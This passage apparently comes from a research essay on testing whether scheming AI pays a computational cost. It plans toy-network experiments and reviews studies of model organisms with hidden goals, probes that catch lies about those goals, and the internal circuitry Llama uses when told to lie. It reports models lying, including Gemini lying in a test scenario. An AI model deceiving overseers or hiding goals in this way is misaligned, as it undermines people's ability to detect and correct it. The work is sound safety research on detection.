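It is also unclear whether a model that gets its goal from a prompt has the goal or is playing a part. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from a published honesty test that cast it as a secret service agent with a breach to hide. The model lied to the president, as the scenario invited, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing its own posture and gaze. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

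Finally, an experimenter can write the network's algorithm by hand. Compilers such as DeepMind's Tracr translate a short program into transformer weights, so the experimenter knows what each layer does. This makes compiled networks useful for calibrating a readout. But they can't show what training tends to produce, because they weren't trained, and their tidy layout may make a readout look more reliable than it would be on learned weights.

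Toy networks trained from scratch seem the best choice for a first experiment, with compiled networks used to calibrate the readout. Fine-tuned language models are more relevant to scheming, but they introduce artefacts that are hard to separate from the effect.

### Traces that fine-tuning leaves behind

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 33 model organisms and their original versions on unrelated web text and compared each pair's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The average difference over the first five tokens often revealed what the fine-tuning data were about. An AI agent with this information and five prompts to the models identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

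A fine-tuned B could therefore differ from A even on inputs that require no decision. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a network can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. When they removed this constant component, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested, but predictions on ordinary text improved in two. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so the problem seems specific to narrow data.

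Their remedy was to mix in unrelated text. Even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, although one model then learned the intended false facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues had less success with equal amounts of each. In eight comparisons using one method of reading activations, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four. The two papers used different models, quirks and tools, so they don't directly contradict each other, but an experimenter can't rely on mixing alone.

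Szablewski and colleagues also found that models that behaved alike differed greatly depending on how they were trained. The same method of reading activations identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model organism's outputs. Shuffling the order of the data made little difference, though they tested this on only one quirk. If A and B got their goals by different methods, the difference between them might mostly reflect the methods. All four models should therefore go through the same training procedure, and a result would be more convincing if it also held under a second one.

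Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the trait. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) propose checking that an organism has the target behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and produces text and activations that look natural. They tested 80 organisms trained to follow hidden decision rules, whose chat-quality scores averaged 85.7% of the original model's. Retraining the organisms on pairs of better and worse responses repaired much of the damage.

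This damage can affect measurements of internal computation. Wang and colleagues tried the logit lens, a technique that turns the network's state at an intermediate layer directly into predicted words, on 19 of the *Lottery* organisms. It revealed the quirk better in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Measuring the settling layer, after which the predicted output stops changing, also relies on predictions from intermediate layers. A damaged B could therefore appear to use more or less computation than A for reasons unrelated to its goal.

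The damage from fine-tuning can also depend on which model wrote the training text. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model to care about animal welfare or its own survival. The model did worse on difficult science questions when GPT-4.1 had written the reasoning in the examples than when the Qwen model had rewritten it. But GPT-4.1's text also produced a stronger trait. So if B learned from another model's reasoning and A did not, B might do worse at the task even with plenty of computation to spare.

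The toy models avoid most of these problems because they learn from scratch, by the same method, on the same grids. Some remain because the experimenter still rewards B and C for different behaviour from A and D in the early stage.

### Checking that B wants the gem and follows the arrows

A network that ignores the arrows and always takes the coin behaves perfectly in every measured episode. The first test therefore changes only one arrow in a grid, so that the arrows lead to red instead of green. B should then turn towards the exit, D should give its signal, and A and C should carry on as before. Wang and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for language models, comparing how often the behaviour appears with and without its trigger.

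B could pass just by learning "green means coin, red means exit", with no interest in the gem. Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in a dog that whines at the door and then starts to play once it is outside. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, a learned habit is more likely.

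The equivalent for B is a situation in which the habit and the goal would produce different actions. The experimenter could show B the square where the gem will arrive and wall off that square. If B takes the coin only to get the gem, it should leave the coin even when the arrows lead to green. A network with only the habit would still take it. The experimenter could also put a gem and a coin side by side again, which is the most important test for C.

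B might fail these tests because it does not understand the wall. Arghal and colleagues warn that failure can reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. Moving towards an object does not always indicate a goal either. In grids with a key but no door, their agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves went towards the key.

Experimenters can also ask language models about their goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models trained to please a particular authority, such as the grader that scores them. When asked whom it was trying to satisfy, the model trained to please the grader named the grader in 99% of its answers. The researchers also tested the models on new scenarios in which authorities disagreed, but these came from the same distribution as the training data. Success on them is therefore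 weaker evidence of a general goal than success in an unfamiliar situation would be.

Training a model on a stated reason doesn't guarantee that the model acts on that reason. de la Fuente and Conmy trained a model to put its answers to maths questions in a box, and it boxed its answers to only 10.3% of other questions. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the rule, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence saying that the question was one of a larger set also raised it, to 62.5%, and they can't explain why. An experimenter who had tested only the sentence stating the rule might have credited the reason with the whole increase.

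Tests of behaviour also can't show when the reasoning happens, so the experimenter has to look inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract a piece of information from the network's activations. If B follows the arrows, a probe on B's middle layers should be able to detect whether the arrows lead to green. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might follow the arrows itself. Running the same probe on A, which doesn't need the answer, gives a baseline.

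*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that are perhaps the closest existing counterpart to A and B. Both deny having the same hidden goal, but one of them has it and is lying. With their chains of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe ranked a lie above an honest denial 99.5% of the time. The probe had learned from a large collection of other falsehoods, which makes it less likely that it was only detecting traces of how the researchers had trained these two models.

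A probe can still find information that the network never uses. To show that B uses the result of its check, the experimenter has to change that result inside the network:

1. Run B on a grid where the arrows lead to red, and record the part of its activations that represents the colour.
2. Run B on an otherwise identical grid where the arrows lead to green, and replace that part with the recorded one.
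3. See whether B now walks to the exit.

If it does, B was relying on the check in the kind of episode the experimenter measures. The same replacement should make D signal and leave A and C unaffected.

The test needs a control replacement because any disturbance might have thrown B off course. Minder and colleagues faced the same problem when they removed the traces of fine-tuning. They rejected random changes as a control because a network may hardly respond to directions that it doesn't use. Instead they used the difference between two activations that the model had produced on ordinary text. The equivalent here would be to swap in an unrelated part of B's own activations from another grid, which should leave B heading for the coin.

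### Can a network want a gem?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers can rarely say with confidence what a language model believes or wants. People usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they can guess its goals. For example, a dog that runs to the kitchen probably wants food and believes there is some there. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, and many combinations of them fit the same behaviour. Its beliefs can also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and they think its belief changed because it was so hard to talk out of the idea afterwards.

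They once hoped that fine-tuned model organisms would solve the problem, but concluded that checking whether training has instilled a belief is as hard as checking for a belief in any other model. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of research on AI scheming, comparing it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers credited a chimpanzee called Nim with forming sentences, until one of them found from the recordings that the trainers had been prompting his signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to use proper controls and say in advance what a more mundane explanation would predict.

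A toy world makes the problem smaller because the cue determines what B should believe about the link, and a network that has never read a story has no characters to imitate. C and D provide examples of two of the mundane explanations: that B differs from A because of its training on gems, or because any check of that depth takes computation. Arghal and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that tests of behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result holds if the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly, and if the experimenter can design its environments. They doubt that these conditions hold for language models. In a toy world, the experimenter controls what the agent sees and the environments it acts in, and can check how closely the network approaches optimal action and perfect generalisation.

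"Wants" can then have a modest meaning. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour, and goals can be attributed in the same way. In that sense, B wants the gem if that assumption predicts what B does in grids unlike those it trained on.

The speed-prior argument, however, requires more than prediction. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program may regularly play a certain kind of attack without representing that kind of attack internally. B might likewise behave as if it wanted the gem without separately reasoning about it, in which case training would have no extra computation to penalise. The replacement test can show that B computes the colour and acts on it, but not that B then reasons that the coin will bring the gem. If B has stored that conclusion as a rule, the measured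 difference leaves out the reasoning that first produced it.

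## Choosing and calibrating a measure of internal computation

Replacing the colour inside B can show that B relies on its check, but the experimenter also needs to measure how much computation the check takes. This requires a readout that rises when a network reasons more, and the experimenter has to test it on reasoning of known length before relying on it. A count of operations and opaque serial depth are both unsuitable because they are the same for all four models.

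### What each readout can detect

A speed prior can penalise depth, size or running time, and a readout that tracks one of these may miss the others.

| Readout | Version of the speed prior it bears on | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Settling layer: the layer after which the predicted output no longer changes | Circuit depth | An early guess that happens to be right looks like a finished computation |
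| Removable layers: how many layers the experimenter can skip without changing the behaviour | Circuit depth, and how much of it is spare | A network may cope without a layer that it normally uses |
| Earliest decodable layer: the first layer from which a probe can extract the answer | Circuit depth | The network may not use the information, or the probe may do part of the work |
| Length of causal paths: the span of layers over which replacing an intermediate result changes the output | Circuit depth | It misses any reasoning that the experimenter didn't think to replace |
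| Components needed: the smallest set of the network's parts that preserves the behaviour | Circuit size | It doesn't separate serial from parallel work |
| Token positions used: how much text the model writes before it acts | Running time, in models that reason in text | Repetition and padding count as much as reasoning |
| Learned stopping: when a network trained to halt by itself does so | Average or maximum running time | The network no longer has fixed compute, so the result may not carry over to ordinary networks |

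A depth readout can miss reasoning completely if the network is wide enough. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a single-layer transformer that answers questions requiring several dependent lookups. Without writing out intermediate steps, it needs either a very wide layer or internal vectors whose size grows roughly as Rᵏ, where R is the number of relations it has learned and k is the number of lookups. With 16 relations, going from one lookup to four raises Rᵏ from 16 to 65,536. The extra reasoning would add no layers, so of the readouts in the table, only the number of components could detect it.

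The running example uses the settling layer because the toy networks produce no text and the prediction is about layers. Measuring the settling layer also takes only one forward pass per grid.

### Defining the settling layer for model B

The experimenter finds the settling layer with the logit lens, which runs the network's output stage after every layer to get a predicted move. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) defines this layer as the earliest one from which the top prediction stays the same as the final prediction.

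That definition would fail for B. The arrows lead to green in 80% of episodes, so B can make the move towards the coin its top prediction before following any of them. This guess is always right in the measured episodes, so the top prediction might never change, however many layers the check takes.

Language models make many guesses of this kind. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up over 75% of top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of final predictions. Later layers overturned almost 80% of those early guesses. The rest would look like computations that had finished in one layer.

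The solution is to track the probabilities of all the moves. Before the check, B should give the exit a probability of about 20%, and afterwards a probability close to zero. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured settling with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) when measured in bits. They counted a token as settled once this distance from the final distribution had fallen to 0.5. For B, the distance between the guess and the final answer is

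JSD((0.8, 0.2), (1, 0)) = H(0.9, 0.1) − ½H(0.8, 0.2) = 0.469 − 0.361 = 0.108,

where H is the entropy in bits. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore count B as settled before it had followed a single arrow. The threshold has to be well below 0.108, say 0.05. B also has to stay within it through all later layers, whereas Chen and colleagues counted a token as settled even if its distribution moved away again.

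Their results also depended on the threshold. They calculated the share of tokens that settled only in roughly the last 15% of layers and compared it with accuracy on maths and science questions. Over 32 combinations of model and test, the average correlation was 0.687, compared with −0.594 for the number of tokens written, so length was a poor measure of useful effort. They varied the threshold on only one combination, where lowering it to 0.25 weakened the relationship. Accuracy is also a poor substitute for a known number of steps, since a model can do a lot of computation and still be wrong.

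### Why the choice comes before the data

An experimenter who picks the measure after seeing the results can often find one that gives the desired answer. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) used three measures and three sets of problems to estimate how far into a network substantial computation continues. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers.

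| Measure of effective depth | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (AIME24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer where updates start to reinforce what is already there | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Layer where the distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| Layer where the top five predictions first overlap sufficiently with the final five | 61 | 59 | 60 |

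Going from everyday situations to school maths, one measure rises by three layers and the other two fall, so harder problems appear to use more or less depth depending on the measure. For a 28-layer model on school maths, the same three measures gave layers 16, 1 and 23. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

Trying several readouts also makes a false positive more likely. If seven independent readouts each had a 5% chance of showing a difference that wasn't there, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Readouts from the same network are not independent, which lowers this figure, but the freedom to choose the threshold and grids raises it again. The experimenter should therefore write down the readout, its threshold, the grids and the statistical test in advance. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) did part of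 this by preregistering that it would take its measurements three quarters of the way through each model.

A second measure of a different kind protects against faults in the first. The settling layer and the earliest decodable layer both rely on decoding, so the same fault can affect both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens depends on intermediate states already having the format that the output stage takes, and *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information a model relies on may never appear as its top prediction. Measuring causal paths avoids both problems because the experimenter changes the states without having to decode them.

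The two kinds of readout can give different results. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models to work out family relationships from chains of statements such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth". In models where they had adjusted only the attention weights, which control how information moves between tokens, the answer appeared in the logit lens at about the same depth for short and long chains. But when they replaced the state at one token with the state from an altered story, they found that the same models used more layers to combine information from longer chains. Using only the logit lens, they would have concluded that chain length made no difference to depth.

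For B, the second readout could be the last layer at which changing the state of an arrow's square still changes the move. The settling layer would remain the main test, and the experimenter would say in advance that a result counts as support only if both readouts point in the same direction.

### Calibration on chains of known length

Compiled networks provide a first check on a readout because the layer that computes the answer is known. If the readout places the answer in a different layer, it is faulty. A readout that passes must also work on learned weights.

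The next step is to train networks with the same 12-layer architecture as A, B, C and D on chains of one to five arrows. D's task is suitable because its goal is the coin and it requires the same moves as A's and B's tasks in the measured episodes. A separate group of networks learns each chain length. Every grid contains the same number of arrows, some of them irrelevant, so longer chains don't make the grid busier. The coloured tile's position must also not reveal its colour, or the network could skip the chain.

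Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) report the closest existing experiment in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on invented facts about people, then asked them questions such as "Who is the teacher of Jennifer's instructor?" The questions required two, three or four lookups, and the models had to answer without writing intermediate steps. With enough training data, the models reached 100% accuracy at all three lookup counts.

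Replacing intermediate results showed that the four-lookup model worked through the chain layer by layer. Changing the first person in the chain had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second mainly affected layers two and three, and later people mattered in deeper layers. In a preliminary experiment, Yao and colleagues also trained shallower networks, with these accuracies:

| Dependent lookups | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
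|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

If success means at least 90% accuracy, two lookups require three layers, and each additional lookup, up to four, requires one more. If it means at least 80%, four lookups require only four layers, and the other counts stay the same. The number of layers added per lookup therefore depends on the accuracy threshold even when the step counts are known, so the experimenter has to fix that threshold beforehand.

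Longer chains also needed more training data. On the larger of the two datasets, three lookups took 10 times as many questions as two, and four took 100 times as many. When the shorter chains were taught first, four lookups took only five times as many questions as two. Most of the difficulty came from the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 20⁴, or 160,000, for four lookups. Four arrows with four possible directions each have only 256 combinations, so the grid networks may need less data. The experimenter should still check that differences in training don't explain the slope.

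The relationship between the readout and the number of steps may be curved, so it helps to plot it before fitting a line. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a wide enough transformer can carry out T dependent steps in about log₂ T layers by combining neighbouring steps in pairs, so eight steps would need about three layers. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025), a trained model tended to learn one step per layer even though a shallower solution existed. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats it as an open question when training leads to such shortcuts.

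Yao and colleagues prove that, if attention doesn't depend on the person in the question, some sets of relations require at least

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

layers, where k is the number of lookups, p the bits of precision, d the width and H the number of attention heads. With 32-bit numbers and the dimensions of their 12-layer model, this works out to one layer for every 2.4 million lookups. The theorem rules out unlimited reasoning at fixed size, but it doesn't explain why their networks needed about one layer per lookup. An experimenter has to measure the slope, and to measure it at chain lengths close to B's.

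Suppose the calibration networks settle at average layers of 4.8, 5.5, 6.4, 7.1 and 8.0 for one to five arrows (these figures, like all those in the running example, are invented). The fitted slope is 0.8 layers per added step. If each average comes from 20 training runs, and runs have a standard deviation of 1.0 layer, the standard error of the slope is 1/√(20 × 10) = 0.07, where 10 is the sum of the squared deviations of the chain lengths from their mean.

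A readout of depth should also stay the same when a change to the task adds no sequential steps. To test this with parallel work, the experimenter can add a second, independent chain of the same length and ask for the signal if either chain leads to red. Combining the two answers may add a step, but the readout should rise by no more than that, however long the chains are, while the number of components needed should rise much more. The experimenter can also test irrelevant changes by mirroring the grid or giving the tiles new colours in training, since neither alters the number of steps.

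The training method can also change the readout. Curth and colleagues found that family relationships became decodable much earlier when they fine-tuned all the weights than when they adjusted only the attention weights, especially in larger models. The calibration networks therefore have to learn by the same method as B, or the slope may not apply to B.

### Evidence that depth readouts follow difficulty

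In large language models, depth readouts often fail to follow difficulty. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, mostly the 70-billion-parameter Llama. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what later layers computed for later tokens. If e_l is the effect of skipping layer l, their depth score is

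d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l,

the average layer number weighted by effect. The score didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of lookups in factual questions, though they tested only 20 examples at each level.

The depth score can miss some reasoning because it counts only effects on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of the network mattered for the current prediction but hardly affected later ones. If a harder question made those layers do more computation for the current prediction, the score would barely change. Their individual examples don't have this weakness, and they agree with the score's result. In an arithmetic problem, the model stopped depending on the numbers at about the same layer, whether they belonged to an early or a late step.

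Hu and colleagues also found little change as problems got harder in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. But a competition problem doesn't necessarily require a long chain of reasoning within one forward pass, because the model writes its solution over many tokens, and most of them may be easy.

Curth and colleagues think that loosely defined difficulty and averaging over many tokens hid the effect. They used family stories with chains of 2 to 10 dependent steps, 100 test stories for each length, and single-token answers. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters. In several of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also bad at the task.

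The pattern was clearer after training on the task. When Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the answers to longer stories appeared later in the network, especially in the larger models. These models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains longer than those in training. In four examples, Csordás and colleagues also found that networks trained from scratch on maths used more depth for later steps, while a fine-tuned Llama model mostly didn't.

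Gupta and colleagues also report that easier tokens need fewer layers, since words such as "the" appear in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. But early layers guess these words most often, so part of the difference may be luck. Difficulty can also affect measures unrelated to depth. *Geometric Signatures* measured how many independent directions a model's internal states varied in as it wrote an answer. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this number was higher for a hard maths problem than for an easy one 96% of the time.

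Small networks trained from scratch are therefore the most promising setting for a depth readout, though the evidence comes from few tasks. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* reports that adding layers gradually during training helps models use their depth more effectively, so even networks with the same final architecture may need separate calibration.

If the calibration curve is flat, the experimenter shouldn't use that readout to compare A and B. Finding no difference would be uninformative, because the readout also fails to detect reasoning that is known to be there. Either the readout is faulty or the networks do the reasoning without using more layers. Training shallower networks, as Yao and colleagues did, can separate these explanations. If shallow networks succeed on short chains but fail on long ones, long chains do need more layers and the readout is missing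 them. If they do equally well on both, longer chains need little or no extra depth in this task, and a speed prior that penalises depth predicts little difference between A and B.

### How small a difference 20 runs can detect

Suppose the calibration succeeds with the invented slope of 0.8. The experimenter then trains each model 20 times from different random weights and calculates the average settling layer for each trained network. These averages have a standard deviation of 1.0 layer across runs of the same model.

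The training run is the unit of replication because the speed-prior argument concerns what training produces. Two runs of B may implement the same check differently, and each resulting network uses its own implementation on every grid. Testing more grids on one network measures that network more precisely, but it provides no information about other networks that the same training could have produced.

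Counting grids as if they were runs can make a result look far more certain than it is. Imagine that the experimenter tests each network on 1,000 grids and that the settling layer varies between grids with a standard deviation of 2.0 layers. Treating the 20,000 measurements per model as independent gives a standard error of about 0.022 layers for the difference between two models. The correct figure is 14 times larger:

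SE = √(1.0²/20 + 1.0²/20) = √0.1 = 0.316 layers.

In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a measured difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.62 layers, to count as significant. If the true difference were exactly 0.62, about half of all experiments would fall short by chance. To pass in 80% of experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable difference is therefore

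(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.316 = 0.886, or about 0.9 layers.

Dividing the figure in layers by 0.8 layers per step gives about 1.1 steps, with a range of 0.9 to 1.3 steps because the slope is uncertain. The experimenter has to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, but allowing for this raises the figure in layers only slightly, to 0.91.

If following the arrows takes B two more steps than A, and each step adds the calibrated amount, the settling layer should rise by 1.6 layers, which an experimenter would almost always detect with 20 runs per model. A single extra step would add 0.8 layers, just below the detection limit, and detecting it as reliably as a difference at the limit would take 25 runs per model. Half a step would take 98. Carlsmith's rough estimate is an effect of 0.1% of the network's depth, which is 0.012 layers in a 12-layer network and would take about 109,000 runs per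 model to detect.

Yao and colleagues used three runs for each main experiment, which was enough for differences as large as theirs. With three runs per model, the smallest detectable difference here would be at least 2.3 layers, or nearly three steps. Yao and colleagues also found that accuracy varied much more between runs when the training data were barely sufficient. The settling layer might also vary more in that case, so before deciding how many networks to train, the experimenter should estimate its standard deviation from pilot runs that have fully learned the task.

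## What a measured difference does and does not confirm

In the invented example, the prediction holds. B settles 1.6 layers later than A on average, with a 95% interval of about 0.96 to 2.24, while B and D differ by only 0.1 layers. At the calibrated 0.8 layers per step, the gap between A and B equals two steps of reasoning, or between 1.1 and 2.9 steps when the uncertainty in the slope is also included.

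This is good evidence that pursuing something as a means takes more computation than pursuing it as a final goal. In episodes where the two models behave identically, a model that pursues the coin as a means to the gem uses more of the network's depth than a model whose final goal is the coin. The small gap between B and D suggests that the goal itself has little effect on the depth used.

### What the extra layers are for

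The four models form a two-by-two design. The table gives their average settling layers relative to A.

| Goal (invented figures) | Can ignore the arrows | Must follow the arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | A: 0 | D: +1.5 |
| Gem | C: 0, if the goal alone adds nothing | B: +1.6 |

If C settles where A does, following the arrows adds (1.5 + 1.6)/2 = 1.55 layers on average, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.0. Having the gem as the goal adds (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05 layers. The extra layers for following the arrows are those needed for a conditional check, and D needs nearly as many, although it follows the arrows only to decide whether to give a signal.

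A speed prior predicts this result, but a model with the intended goal would use the same extra layers if its task required a similar check, such as whether a request is legal. The check therefore puts a schemer at a disadvantage only on tasks where a model with the intended goal doesn't need one.

The gap between B and D is also not exactly zero. Its 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.74 layers, so a check about a goal could take almost one step more than a check that isn't. The design is even less sensitive to an interaction, in which a goal and a check together take more layers than the two do separately. With 20 runs per model, the smallest detectable interaction is about 1.25 layers, or 1.6 steps.

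We can infer little about real schemers from the size of the difference. The difference is 13% of the network's depth, over a hundred times Carlsmith's estimate of 0.1%, but the experimenter chose the length of the chain and could have made it longer.

The result also does not confirm the scarcity claim. The comparison is fair only if B takes the coin as reliably as A, and a network that does two extra steps without performing any worse evidently had spare layers.

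The measured difference also doesn't show which goal training would select. The experimenter rewarded B for getting gems, so B could do well only by following the arrows. Training could not have turned B into a model that pursues the coin and skips the check.

### Other causes of a 1.6-layer difference

A and B make the same moves in the measured episodes, but they may differ in confidence, which affects the settling layer. B's first guess gives the coin a probability of 80%. If its final answer gives the coin 99%, the distance between the two is 0.083, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so the readout can register the check. If its final answer gives the coin only 95%, the distance is 0.039, and B counts as settled before it has followed any arrows. Two groups of networks could therefore do the same computation and get different settling layers. To rule this out, the experimenter can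 compare the models only on grids where both give the coin at least 99%.

Longer or rarer inputs can have a similar effect. All the grids are the same size, but a prompt that makes a language model lie is often longer and more unusual than one that doesn't. Frequency can also mislead in research on human lying. *Lying Takes Time*, a meta-analysis of reaction times by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues (2017), excluded one study whose result was far out of line with the rest and in the opposite direction. Participants in that study answered "yes" on only one trial in ten, always truthfully, and all their lies were "no", so comparing lies with truths also meant comparing common answers with rare ones.

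In *When deception becomes easy*, groups of people had to lie at different rates. Lies took 1,577 milliseconds on average and truths 1,410, but the gap depended on how often the group had to lie. The experimenter can test for a similar effect of frequency in the grid world by retraining all four models with green and red equally common. The first guess then starts 0.311 from the final answer instead of 0.108. If B is late because it follows the arrows, its difference from A should stay close to 1.6 layers.

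Unequal practice is harder to rule out. If the difference between A and B shrinks steadily until training stops, some of the 1.6 layers reflect a lack of practice. If the difference levels off before then, unequal practice is a poor explanation.

Artefacts of the training method, including the traces that fine-tuning leaves in language models, would probably show up in C as well as B, since both learned to prefer the gem. There is also little reason to expect them to grow with the length of the chain. The experimenter can therefore train versions of B on chains of one to five arrows. If following the arrows causes the delay, B should settle about 0.8 layers later for each extra arrow, and A should not change.

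That leaves the possibility that B has a harder task. D controls for this, but imperfectly, because B has to be ready to walk to either of two places and D walks to only one. A stricter version would place a hidden second coin, worth more than the first, at the exit whenever the arrows lead to red. D would then make the same moves as B in every episode, with coins still as its only goal.

### The least that would confirm the cost

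Four results together would confirm the cost claim for this kind of check, provided that the readout has passed its calibration:

1. B settles later than A when their final moves and confidence match, the interval excludes zero, and the second readout points in the same direction.
2. The delay in B grows with the number of arrows at close to the calibrated rate, while A stays where it is.
3. D is late by about as much as B, and C is not. The experimenter has to say beforehand how close is close enough, for example within one step, or 0.8 layers.
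4. Replacing the colour inside B in a measured episode changes its move.

The first result alone would show only that two groups of networks differ. The second would tie the difference to the number of steps, and the third would separate the check from the goal. Without the fourth, B might still be following the arrows regardless of the answer, in which case training could remove the check without changing B's behaviour.

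If C were as late as B, the delay would come from having the gem as a goal or from being trained to have that goal, and caching would not remove the delay.

### A language model that lies on request

The nearest existing study, *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), compares lying with telling the truth, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 layers. A typical lying prompt contains a request for a one-word answer, an instruction to lie, and a question about the capital of Australia. The truthful prompt contains only the question.

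A chat model's input contains a few fixed tokens between the question and the answer that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's reply. These template tokens have no content of their own, and each one is easy to predict from the one before. Huan and colleagues applied the logit lens to these tokens and to the question mark before them.

At the question mark, the late layers confidently predicted the true answer, "Canberra", before the last layer switched to the marker that comes next. At one of the template tokens, the intermediate predictions varied among false answers such as "Sydney" and "Perth", and the last layer again switched to the correct marker. At the last template token, the model's final prediction was "Melbourne". Huan and colleagues call these early predictions rehearsal. They also observed rehearsal in truthful answers, so it isn't a sign of lying, but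 when the model lied, the answers it rehearsed at the template tokens were false.

To find out whether the model needed this work, they switched off parts of the network and measured the effect on lying, averaging over 200 examples. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a component called the MLP, which processes every token separately. The interventions gave a fairly detailed picture of how the model produces a lie:

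- Setting the output of the MLPs at the template tokens to zero, five neighbouring layers at a time, damaged lying most in layers 1 to 15. The model often went back to telling the truth.
- The template tokens picked up the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and the instruction to lie at around layers 11 and 12.
- The last token before the answer read the combined result at around layer 13.

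Huan and colleagues found that switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced false answers to about the rate at which the model makes honest mistakes. They chose the heads one at a time, each time adding the head whose removal reduced lying most. They tested this on questions that the model usually answered correctly when asked normally and almost always answered falsely when told to lie. The general pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, though in later layers, roughly 13 to 23.

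The comparison with truthful answers is the most relevant part for a speed prior. When the model answered truthfully, switching off the same MLPs, or the attention at the template tokens, made little difference. There was a dip near layer 2, which Huan and colleagues attribute to their automatic scoring missing the true answer when the model phrased it differently. They conclude that the model uses the template tokens as a scratchpad specifically for lying.

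The measurements have some problems. A language model rated each response on a ten-point liar score, which places gibberish between the truth and a convincing lie. A lower score can therefore mean that the tested model became more honest or that it broke down, although Huan and colleagues did check that it often returned to the truth. Setting a component's output to zero can also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal operation.

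### What that result says about a speed prior

Huan and colleagues write that the models "steal compute" for lying at the template tokens. This may count against part of the speed-prior argument, although the phrase suggests direct support for it. Predicting the next template token takes almost no computation, so the lie may mostly use spare capacity, and training would then do little to discourage it.

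The study also doesn't measure how much computation a lie takes. It finds components that lying depends on and truthful answers don't, which is evidence that lying involves some additional processing. But an essential component can do very little computation. The study also places the reading of the result at around layer 13 when the model lies, but gives no comparable layer for truthful answers, so both might need the same number of layers.

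Even a clear difference in depth would have had other possible explanations. The prompts differed, since only the lying condition included an extra instruction that the model had to read and combine with the question. The outputs also differed, and finding a plausible wrong city may be harder than recalling a capital. A better control would be to ask the model for an Australian city that is not the capital. It could then answer "Sydney" in both conditions, as a lie in one and truthfully in the other, and any remaining difference would be harder to attribute to the output. This control would serve roughly the same purpose as D in the grid world.

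The user also asked for the lie, so the model was following an instruction. Smith and colleagues distinguish three levels of deception. A stick insect deceives by looking like a twig, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Only the third level makes scheming dangerous. A model can name the wrong capital on request without reasoning about anyone's beliefs.

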